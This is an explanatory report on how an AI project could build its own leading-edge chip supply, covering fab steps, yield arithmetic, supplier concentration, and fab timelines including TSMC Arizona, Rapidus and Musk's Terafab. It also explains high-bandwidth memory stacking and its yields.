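# Building leading-edge chip production independently: time, cost and the effect of AI

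## What would an independent supply of leading-edge AI chips consist of?

Leading-edge chip production uses the most advanced manufacturing methods in volume use, which in late 2026 are those sold as 3 nm and 2 nm. The processors that train and run the newest AI models are made with these methods or the generation just before them. Making them requires a factory, or fab, with specialised machines and materials, nearly all of which come from firms in a few places, mainly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. An independent supply is one that a single company, state or AI project could run without some or all of those firms.

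A leading AI project has reason to consider an independent supply because its growth depends on chips that others make. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them, will be unable to build enough 3 nm capacity for at least two more years, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Dependence also gives governments a way to constrain AI developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes monitoring this supply chain because it is narrow and hard to copy in secret.

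### From bare wafer to finished module

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that AI models rely on. NVIDIA's newest, Rubin, is a useful example. According to NVIDIA, it has two processor dies (a die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) with 336 billion transistors between them, and up to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis reports that the processor dies are made on a 3 nm process and that the memory comes in eight stacks. Each stack is twelve chips high, so one accelerator contains 96 memory chips, two processor dies and some smaller dies that handle input and output.

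Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, which the fab buys from a specialist such as Shin-Etsu in Japan. The fab builds transistors in the wafer's surface and then wires them together above it, one layer at a time.

For each layer, a deposition tool first coats the wafer with a thin film of the material it needs, such as an insulator or a metal. The most precise tools deposit the film one layer of atoms at a time. Lithography then sets the pattern. A machine called a track spreads a light-sensitive liquid, photoresist, over the film, and a scanner projects the pattern of a mask onto it. Light changes the resist chemically, so a developer fluid washes part of it away and leaves a stencil. An etching tool, usually one that uses a plasma of reactive gas, removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare, and a cleaning tool strips off the remaining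 resist. Measurement tools then check that the lines are the right width, that the new layer is aligned with the one below, and that no stray particles have landed on the wafer.

Other machines are used between these steps. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, highlights rapid thermal processing tools, which several stages of fabrication require, and ion implanters, which shoot atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that polishing machines flatten the wafer dozens of times during fabrication. Otherwise, unevenness in each layer would carry into the next, and the scanner could not keep the whole pattern in focus.

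The cycle repeats because each pass produces one patterned layer, and a chip has dozens. The lowest layers form the transistors. Many levels of metal wiring sit above them, each connected vertically to the one below. Making a chip takes more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited by Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Later layers bury mistakes in earlier ones, so fabs measure often, and a new fab with the right machines can still spend a long time finding out what is wrong with its chips.

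The scanner also limits how large a die can be, since it prints the wafer one rectangular field at a time. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives the area of each Rubin die as around 800 mm². That is close to the largest that fits in one field, which is why NVIDIA joins two of them. When the last layer is finished, testers touch each die with fine probes to find the ones that work, and a saw cuts the wafer apart.

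The memory usually comes from a different factory than the logic chips, such as processors. Makers of HBM produce DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, then thin the chips, stack them and connect them vertically. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, 96% of the 48 fabs that can make advanced logic chips make nothing else, and more than 88% of the 79 fabs for commodity memory make only memory. An independent supply of accelerators therefore needs at least two kinds of fab.

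An independent supply also needs a packaging plant. TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries dense, short wiring between them. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Epoch AI estimates that the processor dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before, so the memory must be available by then. Final tests follow, some at raised temperature so that weak parts fail before delivery.

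A domestic logic fab supplies only part of this chain. TSMC's plant in Arizona produced the first American wafer of Blackwell, NVIDIA's previous accelerator, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* reports that the chips still had to go back to Taiwan to be finished. Epoch AI estimates that processor dies account for only 13–14% of spending on AI chip components, and packaging for 15%. It estimates that memory's share grew from 52% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, as total component spending rose from about $22 billion to $52 billion. A project that built only a logic fab would therefore replace about a seventh of its chips' components by cost.

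### Node, yield and wafer starts

A process is the full set of steps and settings that turns a bare wafer into working chips, and the industry calls each generation of process a node. Nodes are named in nanometres, and the names once tracked the size of features on the chip. According to the OECD, this link broke below the 14 and 16 nm nodes, when improvement came to depend on new transistor shapes and the names on marketing. A "3 nm" chip need not have any part that measures 3 nm. The name still indicates roughly how densely a fab can pack transistors and which machines it must own. The OECD says that a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of 13.5 nm wavelength, to make chips at 5 nm and below. Older nodes use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the most advanced DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nm with water between the lens and the wafer. The boundary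 is not entirely sharp, since SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reached 7 nm with DUV machines.

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. In the simplest model, faults fall on the wafer at random, and the chance that a die escapes them is

Y = e^(−A·D)

where A is the area of the die and D the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a round number for illustration (chipmakers rarely publish their own). A phone-sized die of 1 cm² then has a yield of 90%, and an 800 mm² die only 45%. Real defects cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts, and designers rescue others by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. The dependence on area remains, and it makes large AI processors a hard product on which to learn a new process.

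A 300 mm wafer has room for about 64 complete dies of 800 mm². If every die worked, that would be enough for 32 Rubin accelerators. At 45% yield, it is enough for about 14. Halving the defect density would raise yield to 67% and increase output by half, without adding any machines.

Fab size is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production. The average advanced logic fab in the OECD data starts 32,000 wafers of 300 mm a month (72,000 in 8-inch equivalents). At 14 accelerators per wafer, such a fab would make the processor dies for about 450,000 Rubins a month. This is only a rough guide, because the OECD counts everything below 20 nm as advanced. Memory fabs are larger still. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron plan several that will each start 150,000 to 200,000 wafers of 300 mm a month. This is partly because HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer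 capacity per bit as standard DRAM, according to The Decoder.

### Who supplies each link

Several AI developers already design their own accelerators. Marciniak lists Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. Firms such as Broadcom and Marvell help customers design others. All of these companies outsource manufacturing, so the dependence that matters here begins after the design stage.

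Most of the market shares below come from two compilations. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered figures from market trackers as of July 2026, and CSET analysed toolmakers' revenue for 2024. Lin's data are from about 2021.

| Link | Leading suppliers | How many, and how dominant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Three firms hold 74% | Akimitsu, Marciniak |
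| EUV scanners | ASML | One | Akimitsu |
| Most advanced DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon | Two; Nikon has 9% | Lin |
| Deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US firms 61%, Japanese 15% | CSET, Marciniak |
| Dry etching tools | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US firms 59%, Japanese 29%, Chinese 11% | CSET, Lin |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | Five firms hold 90% | Akimitsu, Marciniak |
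| Photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | A few, mainly Japanese | Marciniak |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Three; TSMC has about 90% | Epoch AI, Marciniak |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three; the largest has about 57% | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | One firm has about 90% | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu measures how concentrated each link in the supply chain is by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, equivalent to 2.4 firms of equal size. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and EUV scanners score 10,000. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

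Market shares in logic chips depend on which chips are counted. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market, Samsung 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. Those shares include chips for cars, screens and power supplies made on much older processes. Epoch AI's figure of about 90% covers only advanced nodes, so it is the relevant one for AI accelerators.

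### Four degrees of independence

"Making one's own chips" can mean anything from running a factory full of other firms' machines to refining the chemicals the factory uses. This range covers four degrees of independence, and an estimate of time or cost means little unless it is clear which degree it refers to.

A project can own and run a fab but buy every tool and license the process from another company. It then no longer has to wait for TSMC's capacity, but it still needs the licensor's know-how and the toolmakers' engineers and spare parts. The current example is Rapidus, a Japanese company building a 2 nm fab with technology from IBM. Elon Musk's proposed Terafab would also start with bought tools.

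A company with its own process has also developed the manufacturing recipe, but it still buys the tools. At the leading edge, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have this degree of independence. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, with TSMC's first expected in the third. All three depend on ASML, which TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* describes as the world's only supplier of EUV systems. Samsung comes closest to producing a whole accelerator itself, since it makes both leading-edge logic and high-bandwidth memory.

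No leading-edge chipmaker builds all its own tools and buys only their parts and the materials. Even whole countries face this obstacle. The Netherlands makes EUV scanners but has no leading-edge fab, while the United States has leading-edge fabs and leads in deposition and etching but makes no EUV scanners. China is the only state with a programme to produce the full set of tools at home, and its chipmakers still relied on foreign vendors for lithography and high-end inspection, according to the market research firm Yole Group.

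Own parts and materials is the furthest degree of independence, in which the project would also make the lenses, lasers, pumps, gases, resists and wafers that tools and fabs consume. No company or state has reached it. Cheap inputs matter here as much as expensive ones. Akimitsu derives that when an input's price rises by one per cent, the product's cost rises by one per cent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. A resist that makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost could therefore double in price and add only about a thousandth to it, but if the supplier stops selling, the fab cannot print. A substitute would have to meet the same purity standard and pass the customer's qualification tests, which Marciniak describes as lengthy, before going into production.

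## How long does a leading-edge fab take when the tools can be bought?

The easiest way to gain some independence is to build a fab with bought tools and a licensed process. This avoids the decades of work needed to develop the machines, so every harder route takes at least as long. Recent projects that did not pause construction have taken, or are expected to take, three and a half to four and a half years from ground-breaking to volume production.

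### The stages of a fab

A builder first needs a site with stable ground and a large supply of power and water, along with permits for construction, emissions and waste water. It usually negotiates tax terms at the same time. TSMC took eleven months from announcing its site to breaking ground in Arizona, Intel took eight in Ohio, and Rapidus took seven in Hokkaido.

The shell and cleanroom come next. The floor under the scanners must be almost free of vibration and the air almost free of dust. A level below the floor holds the pumps, pipes and cables that serve the tools. Fitters then connect each tool to power, gases, chemicals and exhaust, and the toolmakers' engineers calibrate it. Rapidus must install and calibrate more than 200 tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*.

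Once the tools form a complete line, engineers run test wafers. They often begin with SRAM, a memory circuit whose regular grid makes faults easy to locate. During the yield ramp that follows, they trace faults and change the process until the line produces enough working chips to sell. Each round takes weeks or months, because new wafers have to pass through the line to test the changes.

TSMC had to submit a yearly budget when it applied for a limit on its school taxes for a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas, so the planned cost of each stage is unusually clear. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, TSMC would spend $8.6 billion on buildings from 2027 to 2029 and $14 billion on machinery and equipment from 2029 to 2032. Production would start in 2031 and reach full scale in 2032.

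| Stage | Time in recent projects | Share of TSMC's Texas budget |
|---|---|---|
| Site, permits and tax terms | 7–11 months | Small |
| Shell and cleanroom, up to the first tools | 15–20 months | 38% (buildings) |
| Tool installation, up to the first test wafers | 7–16 months | 43% (equipment bought before the opening year) |
| Yield ramp, up to volume production | 6–8 months for TSMC in Arizona; 27–32 months in Rapidus's plan | 19% (equipment bought from the opening year on) |

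The equipment budget also covers the cleanroom's power, air, water and gas systems, so the production tools account for less than 62% of the total. TSMC would spend about 81% of the money by the end of 2030, before the fab's first year of sales, and would hire nearly 90% of the 2,099 staff by the end of 2029. An owner therefore needs to finance the project and train staff for years before it earns revenue.

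The Texas schedule doesn't show how fast TSMC could build a fab, because the company has not committed to the site and has nearly 20 other fabs in progress. A 2 nm fab that opened in 2031 would also trail TSMC's leading edge by at least one generation. The price is a more useful guide. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2 nm fab with about 20,000 wafer starts a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion, more than TSMC has budgeted in Texas.

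### Four projects against their plans

Four recent projects show how far plans slip. The dates for Samsung and Intel are those the companies gave in 2025.

| Project | Announced | Ground broken | First test wafers | Volume production | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | April 2021 | April 2024 | Planned 2024; began late 2024 | Planned $12 billion; TSMC later gave $40 billion for two fabs |
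| Samsung Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | 2022 | Not before 2026 | Planned late 2024; moved to 2026 | Planned $17 billion; later over $37 billion, including work in Austin |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | January 2022 | September 2022 | None | Planned 2025; moved to 2030–31 | Planned over $20 billion for two fabs; later about $28 billion |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | Site named February 2023 | September 2023 | July 2025 | Planned for October 2027 to March 2028 | About ¥5 trillion |

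TSMC's Arizona fab met its original production date, although the company had warned in 2023 that a shortage of skilled workers would push production into 2025. The fab runs a 4 nm process that TSMC had already brought to high yield in Taiwan, and experienced staff came from Taiwan to install it, an advantage few newcomers could match. Volume production began only six to eight months after the first test wafers.

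TSMC is now repeating the method with less delay. According to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*, the company planned to move tools into its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2026 and expects volume production of 3 nm chips there in the third quarter of 2027. That leaves about a year to install the tools and ramp up production. The company also reports that yields in Arizona are comparable to those in Taiwan.

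Samsung's and Intel's delays had more to do with customers and money than with construction. Samsung delayed the Taylor fab while it lacked a large buyer, then signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla in July 2025. Intel slowed its Ohio project as its losses grew and it failed to attract outside customers. Evertiq's *Record volume of IC wafer capacity coming online in 2025* shows that the market research firm Knometa still listed Ohio among the fabs due to open in 2025. Knometa also found that a market downturn had led owners to postpone several fabs begun in 2022.

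An AI developer that needed the chips itself and had the cash could avoid this kind of delay. The more relevant comparisons are the Arizona fab, which copied a working process, and Rapidus, which is bringing an unproven one into production.

### What Rapidus got from IBM

Rapidus was founded in August 2022 with backing from the Japanese government and large Japanese companies. It had no fab and no process. In December 2022 it signed an agreement with IBM to develop IBM's 2 nm technology for manufacture in Japan, and it sent engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn it.

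IBM had shown a 2 nm test chip in 2021. The gate in its transistors surrounds the channel on all four sides, which controls the current better than the older design's three-sided gate. Rapidus received this working transistor design, the steps for making it and access to the people who had developed it. IBM could not provide a process with a record of high yield in volume production, because it sold its chip factories in 2015 and now does only research in chip manufacturing.

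Rapidus built its fab quickly. It received its first EUV scanner 15 months after breaking ground, started a pilot line in April 2025 and announced working 2 nm transistors that July. Under the business plan it gave the Japanese government, it plans to start production in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year at 6,000 wafers a month, and to reach about 25,000 within a year. Production would start 27 to 32 months after the first working transistors, about four times as long as TSMC needed in Arizona.

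Rapidus remains on its published schedule, but it still has to improve its yield, which Tom's Hardware, citing Kyoto News, describes as the company's most difficult hurdle. It also needs customers for 25,000 wafers a month made with a process that nobody has used before. Rallies' *Elon Musk and Intel Launch Terafab to Supply Tesla*, a brief market summary, puts Japanese state support at ¥2.6 trillion ($16.3 billion) by March 2027, about half of the ¥5 trillion Rapidus expected to need. The Japanese government has had to carry much of the risk even though Rapidus licensed its process.

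### The queue for EUV scanners

A company with enough money to buy the tools may still be unable to get them. ASML sold 53 EUV scanners in 2023, 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, and TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers compete for them. In 2022 ASML set a goal of being able to build 90 standard EUV scanners a year by 2025 or 2026. Delivery usually takes 12 to 18 months from the order.

Suppose each 2 nm wafer needs 25 EUV exposures and a scanner makes 2,500 exposures a day (both are round numbers for illustration). One scanner then supports about 3,000 wafer starts a month. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month needs seven scanners, about 15% of ASML's 2025 output. A rich newcomer could plausibly obtain that many, especially if it ordered early. A complex that starts 300,000 logic wafers a month would need about 100, or two years of ASML's output at the 2025 rate.

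The limit therefore matters most to a project to replace a large part of the world's capacity. For a single fab, it mainly determines how early the owner has to order. If tools must arrive about a year before volume production, as at TSMC's second Arizona fab, the owner needs to order scanners two to two and a half years before the first products.

### Terafab's plans and budget

Terafab is the closest existing case of an AI project building its own chip supply. Elon Musk announced it in March 2026 as a venture of Tesla and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. It aims to make enough chips each year to draw a trillion watts, compared with about 20 billion watts' worth made worldwide now, according to Manufacturing Dive. Musk says outside suppliers could not meet his companies' needs.

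The project has two sites. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports that SpaceX broke ground on the first, a research facility at Tesla's factory in Austin, in April 2026. Musk put its cost at about $3 billion and its capacity at "maybe a few thousand wafers per month", according to a CNBC report reproduced by SemiWiki (2026). The Edge Singapore puts the pilot line's capacity at 3,000 wafers per month.

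The Austin team aims to produce a working SRAM test chip in May or June 2027. It then plans to make and test about ten chip designs a year, according to IT之家's *马斯克半导体工厂 Terafab 规划曝光，存储芯片产能直接对标三星*. Musk compares this to how SpaceX develops rockets, with frequent tests and early failures accepted. The companies hope to shorten a chip's development cycle from 6–9 months to a few weeks by making masks and packaging chips on the same site. Shorter queues and less transport would help, but the wafers would still have to go through every production step.

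The main complex is in Grimes County, about 70 miles northwest of Houston. The first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). Logic, memory and packaging would share one campus of 100 million square feet. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2 nm logic fab costs $25 billion to $35 billion for 20,000 wafer starts a month. At that rate, $16.8 billion would buy 10,000 to 13,000 a month, and fewer if part of the money went to memory or packaging. That is smaller than an ordinary leading-edge fab but still useful, since 10,000 wafers would yield processor dies for 140,000 accelerators a month at the previous section's illustrative figure of 14 Rubin-sized accelerators per wafer.

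The project's applications for tax relief contain larger figures. The Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026) reproduces the company's description of up to four phases that would cost $55 billion to $119 billion. The application uses the lower figure for the "initial phases", though some news reports, including CNBC's, called it the price of the first phase. The later announcement priced phase one at $16.8 billion.

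The phases are also far apart. The company would finish the first in 2028, build the second from 2029 to 2031 and build the fourth in 2035 and 2036, according to the Texas Comptroller. Phases two and three would each bring about $23.8 billion of investment to one of the two school districts involved, according to Terafab AI's *Project Description* and its companion for the third phase. The company would decide whether to start each new phase only after finishing the one before.

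### The process and the tools

Terafab will rely on Intel for its logic process. Intel joined the project in April 2026, and Musk told Tesla's investors that the fab would use Intel's 14A, the generation after its current 2 nm-class process. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed in October that the company was still involved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, the two sides have not published terms, and although observers expect a licence, it is unclear whether Intel would help ramp up production.

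That last point could add a year or more. TSMC moved a mature process to Arizona with its own staff, whereas Intel has not yet produced 14A chips in volume anywhere. If Terafab starts on 14A, its engineers will be learning the process while Intel is still improving it. The project has begun to hire people with relevant experience. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Tesla recruited as Terafab's director Gary Jiang, who spent 17 years in manufacturing at Intel and ran tool installation for its 18A process.

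TSMC could also provide experience, but Musk has rejected its terms. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed talks about Terafab's capacity and said TSMC would have to run any fab it took part in. Musk replied that his companies would build and run the fab, and TSMC could at most sublease part of it. A TSMC line inside the building would need its own tools, process and staff, so it would add little to Terafab's own ability to make chips.

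Hornbeck (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s team reaches out to suppliers for Terafab chip project* that the project's staff began looking for tools in April 2026, when they asked Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research for prices and delivery times. The Edge Singapore reported that the project offered to pay well above the quoted prices for priority, but had placed no firm orders because it had not yet chosen a technology or location. Musk has also spoken to ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who called him "very serious" about the factory.

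Terafab's buyers visited Japan in the autumn and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. They also met about ten South Korean suppliers and signed confidentiality agreements with some of them. Press reports describe orders as under way but do not name any supplier with a signed contract or give a contract value.

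Musk's target for volume production at Terafab is the second half of 2028, and other reports narrow it to the third quarter. To meet the third-quarter target, SpaceX would have to reach volume production 21 to 23 months after the start of construction in October 2026. TSMC's first Arizona fab took 42 to 44 months, and Rapidus expects to take 49 to 54. Even if Terafab matched the fastest time in each row of the table above, it would need 28 months and reach volume production in early 2029. At the pace of Arizona or Rapidus, it would do so between spring 2030 and spring 2031.

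Terafab also needed to order its scanners between early and mid-2026 to have them running a year before the third quarter of 2028, and in April it still had no firm orders. ASML could move it up the queue, or Intel could give up machines it has on order, but neither company has announced plans to do so. Of the $10.4 billion planned for the first phase in the Anderson-Shiro school district, 63% would enter service only in 2028, the year Musk expects volume production.

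The Austin facility is the best reason to expect a faster schedule, because engineers could start learning the process there while builders worked on the main site. Rapidus and TSMC Arizona had no second line nearby, although both learned part of their process elsewhere. Musk called the dates "very aggressive" and said they had "big error bars". Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told CNBC that he sees Terafab as a 15-year strategy.

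### Built, contracted and announced

Little of Terafab exists yet, and neither site has produced a chip. In June the company had not filed any of the permits it needed, according to Texas Scorecard's *SpaceX Requests Tax Break for Chip Manufacturing Facility*. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that construction of the first phase started in October and that Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, ranked it as the largest non-residential project begun in the United States that month. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) has photographs of new buildings going up at the end of November.

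The firmest published contracts concern taxes. SpaceX agreed with Grimes County to invest at least $5 billion by the end of 2030, though a 10% tolerance lowers the minimum to $4.5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This binding commitment is about a quarter of the first phase and 4% of the $119 billion. In return, SpaceX pays the county $20 million a year instead of full property tax. It can leave for any reason with 30 days' notice, but would have to repay up to three years of tax savings. Texas has added a $30 million grant.

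The agreements the fab needs were still missing when Cape Fear Advisors reviewed the record in July. SpaceX told investors that its framework with Tesla left costs and timing to later negotiations, and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. Intel has since confirmed its interest but has not disclosed a binding licence. SpaceX can still drop the phases it has announced beyond the first, which account for most of the planned spending.

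### Where the million wafers come from

One figure given for Terafab is a million wafers a month by 2032. Musk had already said in March that the factory would start at 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reach a million (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but he gave no year for the larger number.

The year comes from a Nikkei report of 9 November 2026. The South Korean reporter 오 writes in *머스크 반도체 공장 '테라팹' 본격 시동...日 장비업체에 발주 타진* that, according to Nikkei, Terafab had informally told Japanese toolmakers and others that it aimed for a million wafers a month from 2032, about 700,000 for memory and more than 300,000 for logic. Tom's Hardware, citing South Korea's Financial News, gives the date as "after 2032".

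Other outlets turned the earliest date into a deadline. IT之家 wrote that Terafab planned to reach the target in 2032, and the Russian article *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* gave the date as "by 2032". The original figure was also a remark to suppliers, not a published plan, and a buyer with no record in chipmaking has good reason to show toolmakers a large future volume.

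SpaceX's tax filings do not support a million wafers in 2032, because only the first two phases would be complete by then and the fourth would not be finished until 2036. The $119 billion planned for all four phases is also too little. Tom's Hardware estimates that 300,000 logic wafers a month would cost $375 billion to $525 billion, three to four times that budget, before any spending on memory. Spending the whole $119 billion on logic would pay for capacity of 68,000 to 95,000 wafers a month.

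Terafab's logic target alone would also be large relative to the whole industry. SEMI (2025), the trade association for chip equipment and materials, forecast that the world's fabs would have a total capacity of just over 500,000 wafers a month at 2 nm and below in 2028. Terafab would need additional capacity equal to more than half of that.

### Which degree Terafab would reach

If the plan succeeds, Terafab will reach the first degree of independence in logic chips, which is owning a fab. Making masks and packaging chips on the same campus would bring more of the supply chain under SpaceX's control, but SpaceX would still need ASML's scanners, Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's machines, Japanese resists and Intel's recipe.

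The project could go further with memory, because it is advertising for engineers to develop its own DRAM process and has named no partner to license one from. There it would be attempting the second degree, developing its own process, with no experience of the first.

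## What would it take to make high-bandwidth memory and join it to the processor?

A project that built its own logic fab would still have to buy HBM, the most expensive part of an AI accelerator. To make HBM itself, a company needs a DRAM process good enough to compete in the ordinary memory market and a way to thin the finished chips, stack them and connect them vertically with very few failures. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* lists what stacking adds to the work: vertical connections through each chip, very fine wiring, heat management, packaging and testing. The two requirements also interact, since a memory chip that runs slightly too hot may work well alone but fail in a stack of twelve.

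### The memory chip

Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with one transistor as the switch. To read the bit, the chip turns on the transistor, and the charge flows onto a long wire, where a sense amplifier detects the small change in voltage. Reading empties the cell, so the amplifier writes the bit back. The chip also rewrites every cell many times a second because the charge leaks away.

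This simple cell makes DRAM cheap. SRAM, the memory inside processors, costs at least about 100 times as much per byte, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*. The capacitor is the hard part to make. It must hold enough charge for the amplifier to detect, but each new generation of DRAM leaves it less area, so manufacturers build it upwards as a cylinder many times taller than it is wide. Etching tools must drill billions of holes straight down to form these cylinders, and deposition tools must line each hole with an insulator a few nanometres thick. Logic fabs have little use for these steps, so a licence for Intel's or IBM's logic process brings a project no closer to making memory.

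Manufacturers name the recent generations of DRAM 1a, 1b and 1c, from older to newer. A newer generation fits more bits into the same area and uses less power per bit, which matters more in a stack because heat is harder to remove. Leading-edge DRAM depends less on EUV lithography than leading-edge logic does. Micron (2024) announced that it was making HBM3E, the generation before today's HBM4, on its 1-beta process. That process used only DUV lithography, so a newcomer without EUV scanners could in principle make HBM one generation behind the best.

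### Turning chips into a stack

HBM is fast because it has many connections. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 in a standard server memory module. Each line can carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, which gives the stack about 1.2 terabytes a second. Wires around the edge of a chip could not provide that many lines, so manufacturers run the connections through the chips.

These connections are through-silicon vias (TSVs). To make them, the fab etches thousands of narrow holes into each chip, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. SK hynix's *First Movers on a Path That No-one Has Taken Before* (2022), in which the Korean company's engineers describe developing HBM3, credits TSVs with the gains in speed and capacity.

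The holes reach only part of the way through the wafer, which is about 775 micrometres thick. The manufacturer fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds its back until the copper in the holes shows, which leaves chips thinner than a human hair. Taller stacks need even thinner chips, because the stack has to fit under the same cooling plate as the processor. SK hynix fitted twelve chips into HBM3 at the same total height as the previous generation's eight. Silicon this thin bends easily, and a bent chip leaves gaps where it should touch its neighbour.

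SK hynix joins the chips with moulded underfill. It stacks chips that carry tiny solder bumps, heats the stack so that the solder melts, and then fills the gaps with a liquid resin that hardens. TrendForce (2025) reports that Samsung and Micron instead place a non-conductive film between the chips and press each one down with heat, so that the solder pushes through the film. Pressure keeps thin chips flat, but the machine has to bond every layer separately. SK hynix also used film for its first two generations and changed to underfill in 2019, according to The Next Platform's *We Can’t Get Enough HBM, Or Stack It Up High Enough*.

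Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces of insulator and copper until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together so that the insulators stick, and heats them until the copper pads expand and fuse. *M3D-FLOW* (2026), a design study of stacked memory, gives a spacing of 1 to 3 micrometres between the pads and up to 110,000 connections per square millimetre. Removing the solder also makes the stack thinner and helps heat escape.

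Manufacturers have been slow to adopt hybrid bonding because it requires very clean, flat surfaces. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) identifies trapped voids as one of the main barriers to volume production and shows that stacking more layers affects how the edges peel apart. It also finds that chip thickness and alignment must improve together, because an error in either can leave a bond incomplete. SK hynix developed hybrid bonding for 16-chip stacks as a backup in case its existing method gave poor yields.

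The base die sits at the bottom of the stack and passes data between the memory and the processor. Memory companies used to make it with their own DRAM processes, but HBM4 needs a logic process. Samsung makes its base die at 4 nm in its own fabs, while SK hynix buys its base dies from TSMC. Centrum.cz's *HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie* reports that customers can now order custom base dies. NVIDIA, for example, wants to move the memory controller there to free space on the processor. An AI project with its own logic fab could make this part more easily than a newcomer that made only memory.

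Manufacturers test the chips before stacking them and again as a stack, often at high temperature, because they cannot repair a chip in the middle of a finished stack. Taller stacks are harder to test. Unoh Kwon, a vice president at SK hynix, told a 2026 conference that in stacks of up to 20 chips, bending accumulates with each layer and ordinary inspection can miss hidden defects, according to *AI Is Both the Problem and the Solution Driving Semiconductor Manufacturing Forward* (2026).

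### The yield of a stack

Suppose that one bad layer ruins a stack and that layers fail independently. If each layer has a chance p of bonding correctly, a stack of n layers has a yield of

Y = pⁿ

Twelve layers at 99% each give 89% good stacks. At 95% each, they give only 54%.

| Chance that each layer works | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 82% |
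| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% | 54% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% | 12% |

The formula fits the few published figures. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA’s 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025) cites a Korean report that Micron's HBM3E yields were about 75% for eight-layer stacks and 70% for twelve-layer stacks. A 75% yield for eight layers implies 96.5% per layer, which would give 65% for twelve. Micron's reported twelve-layer yield was slightly higher, perhaps because it had improved its process by the time it made the taller stacks.

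A failed stack also wastes the good chips inside it. At 89% yield, a manufacturer uses 13.5 chips for each working stack of twelve, and at 54% it uses 22. Low yield therefore uses up DRAM capacity as well as time on the bonding machines.

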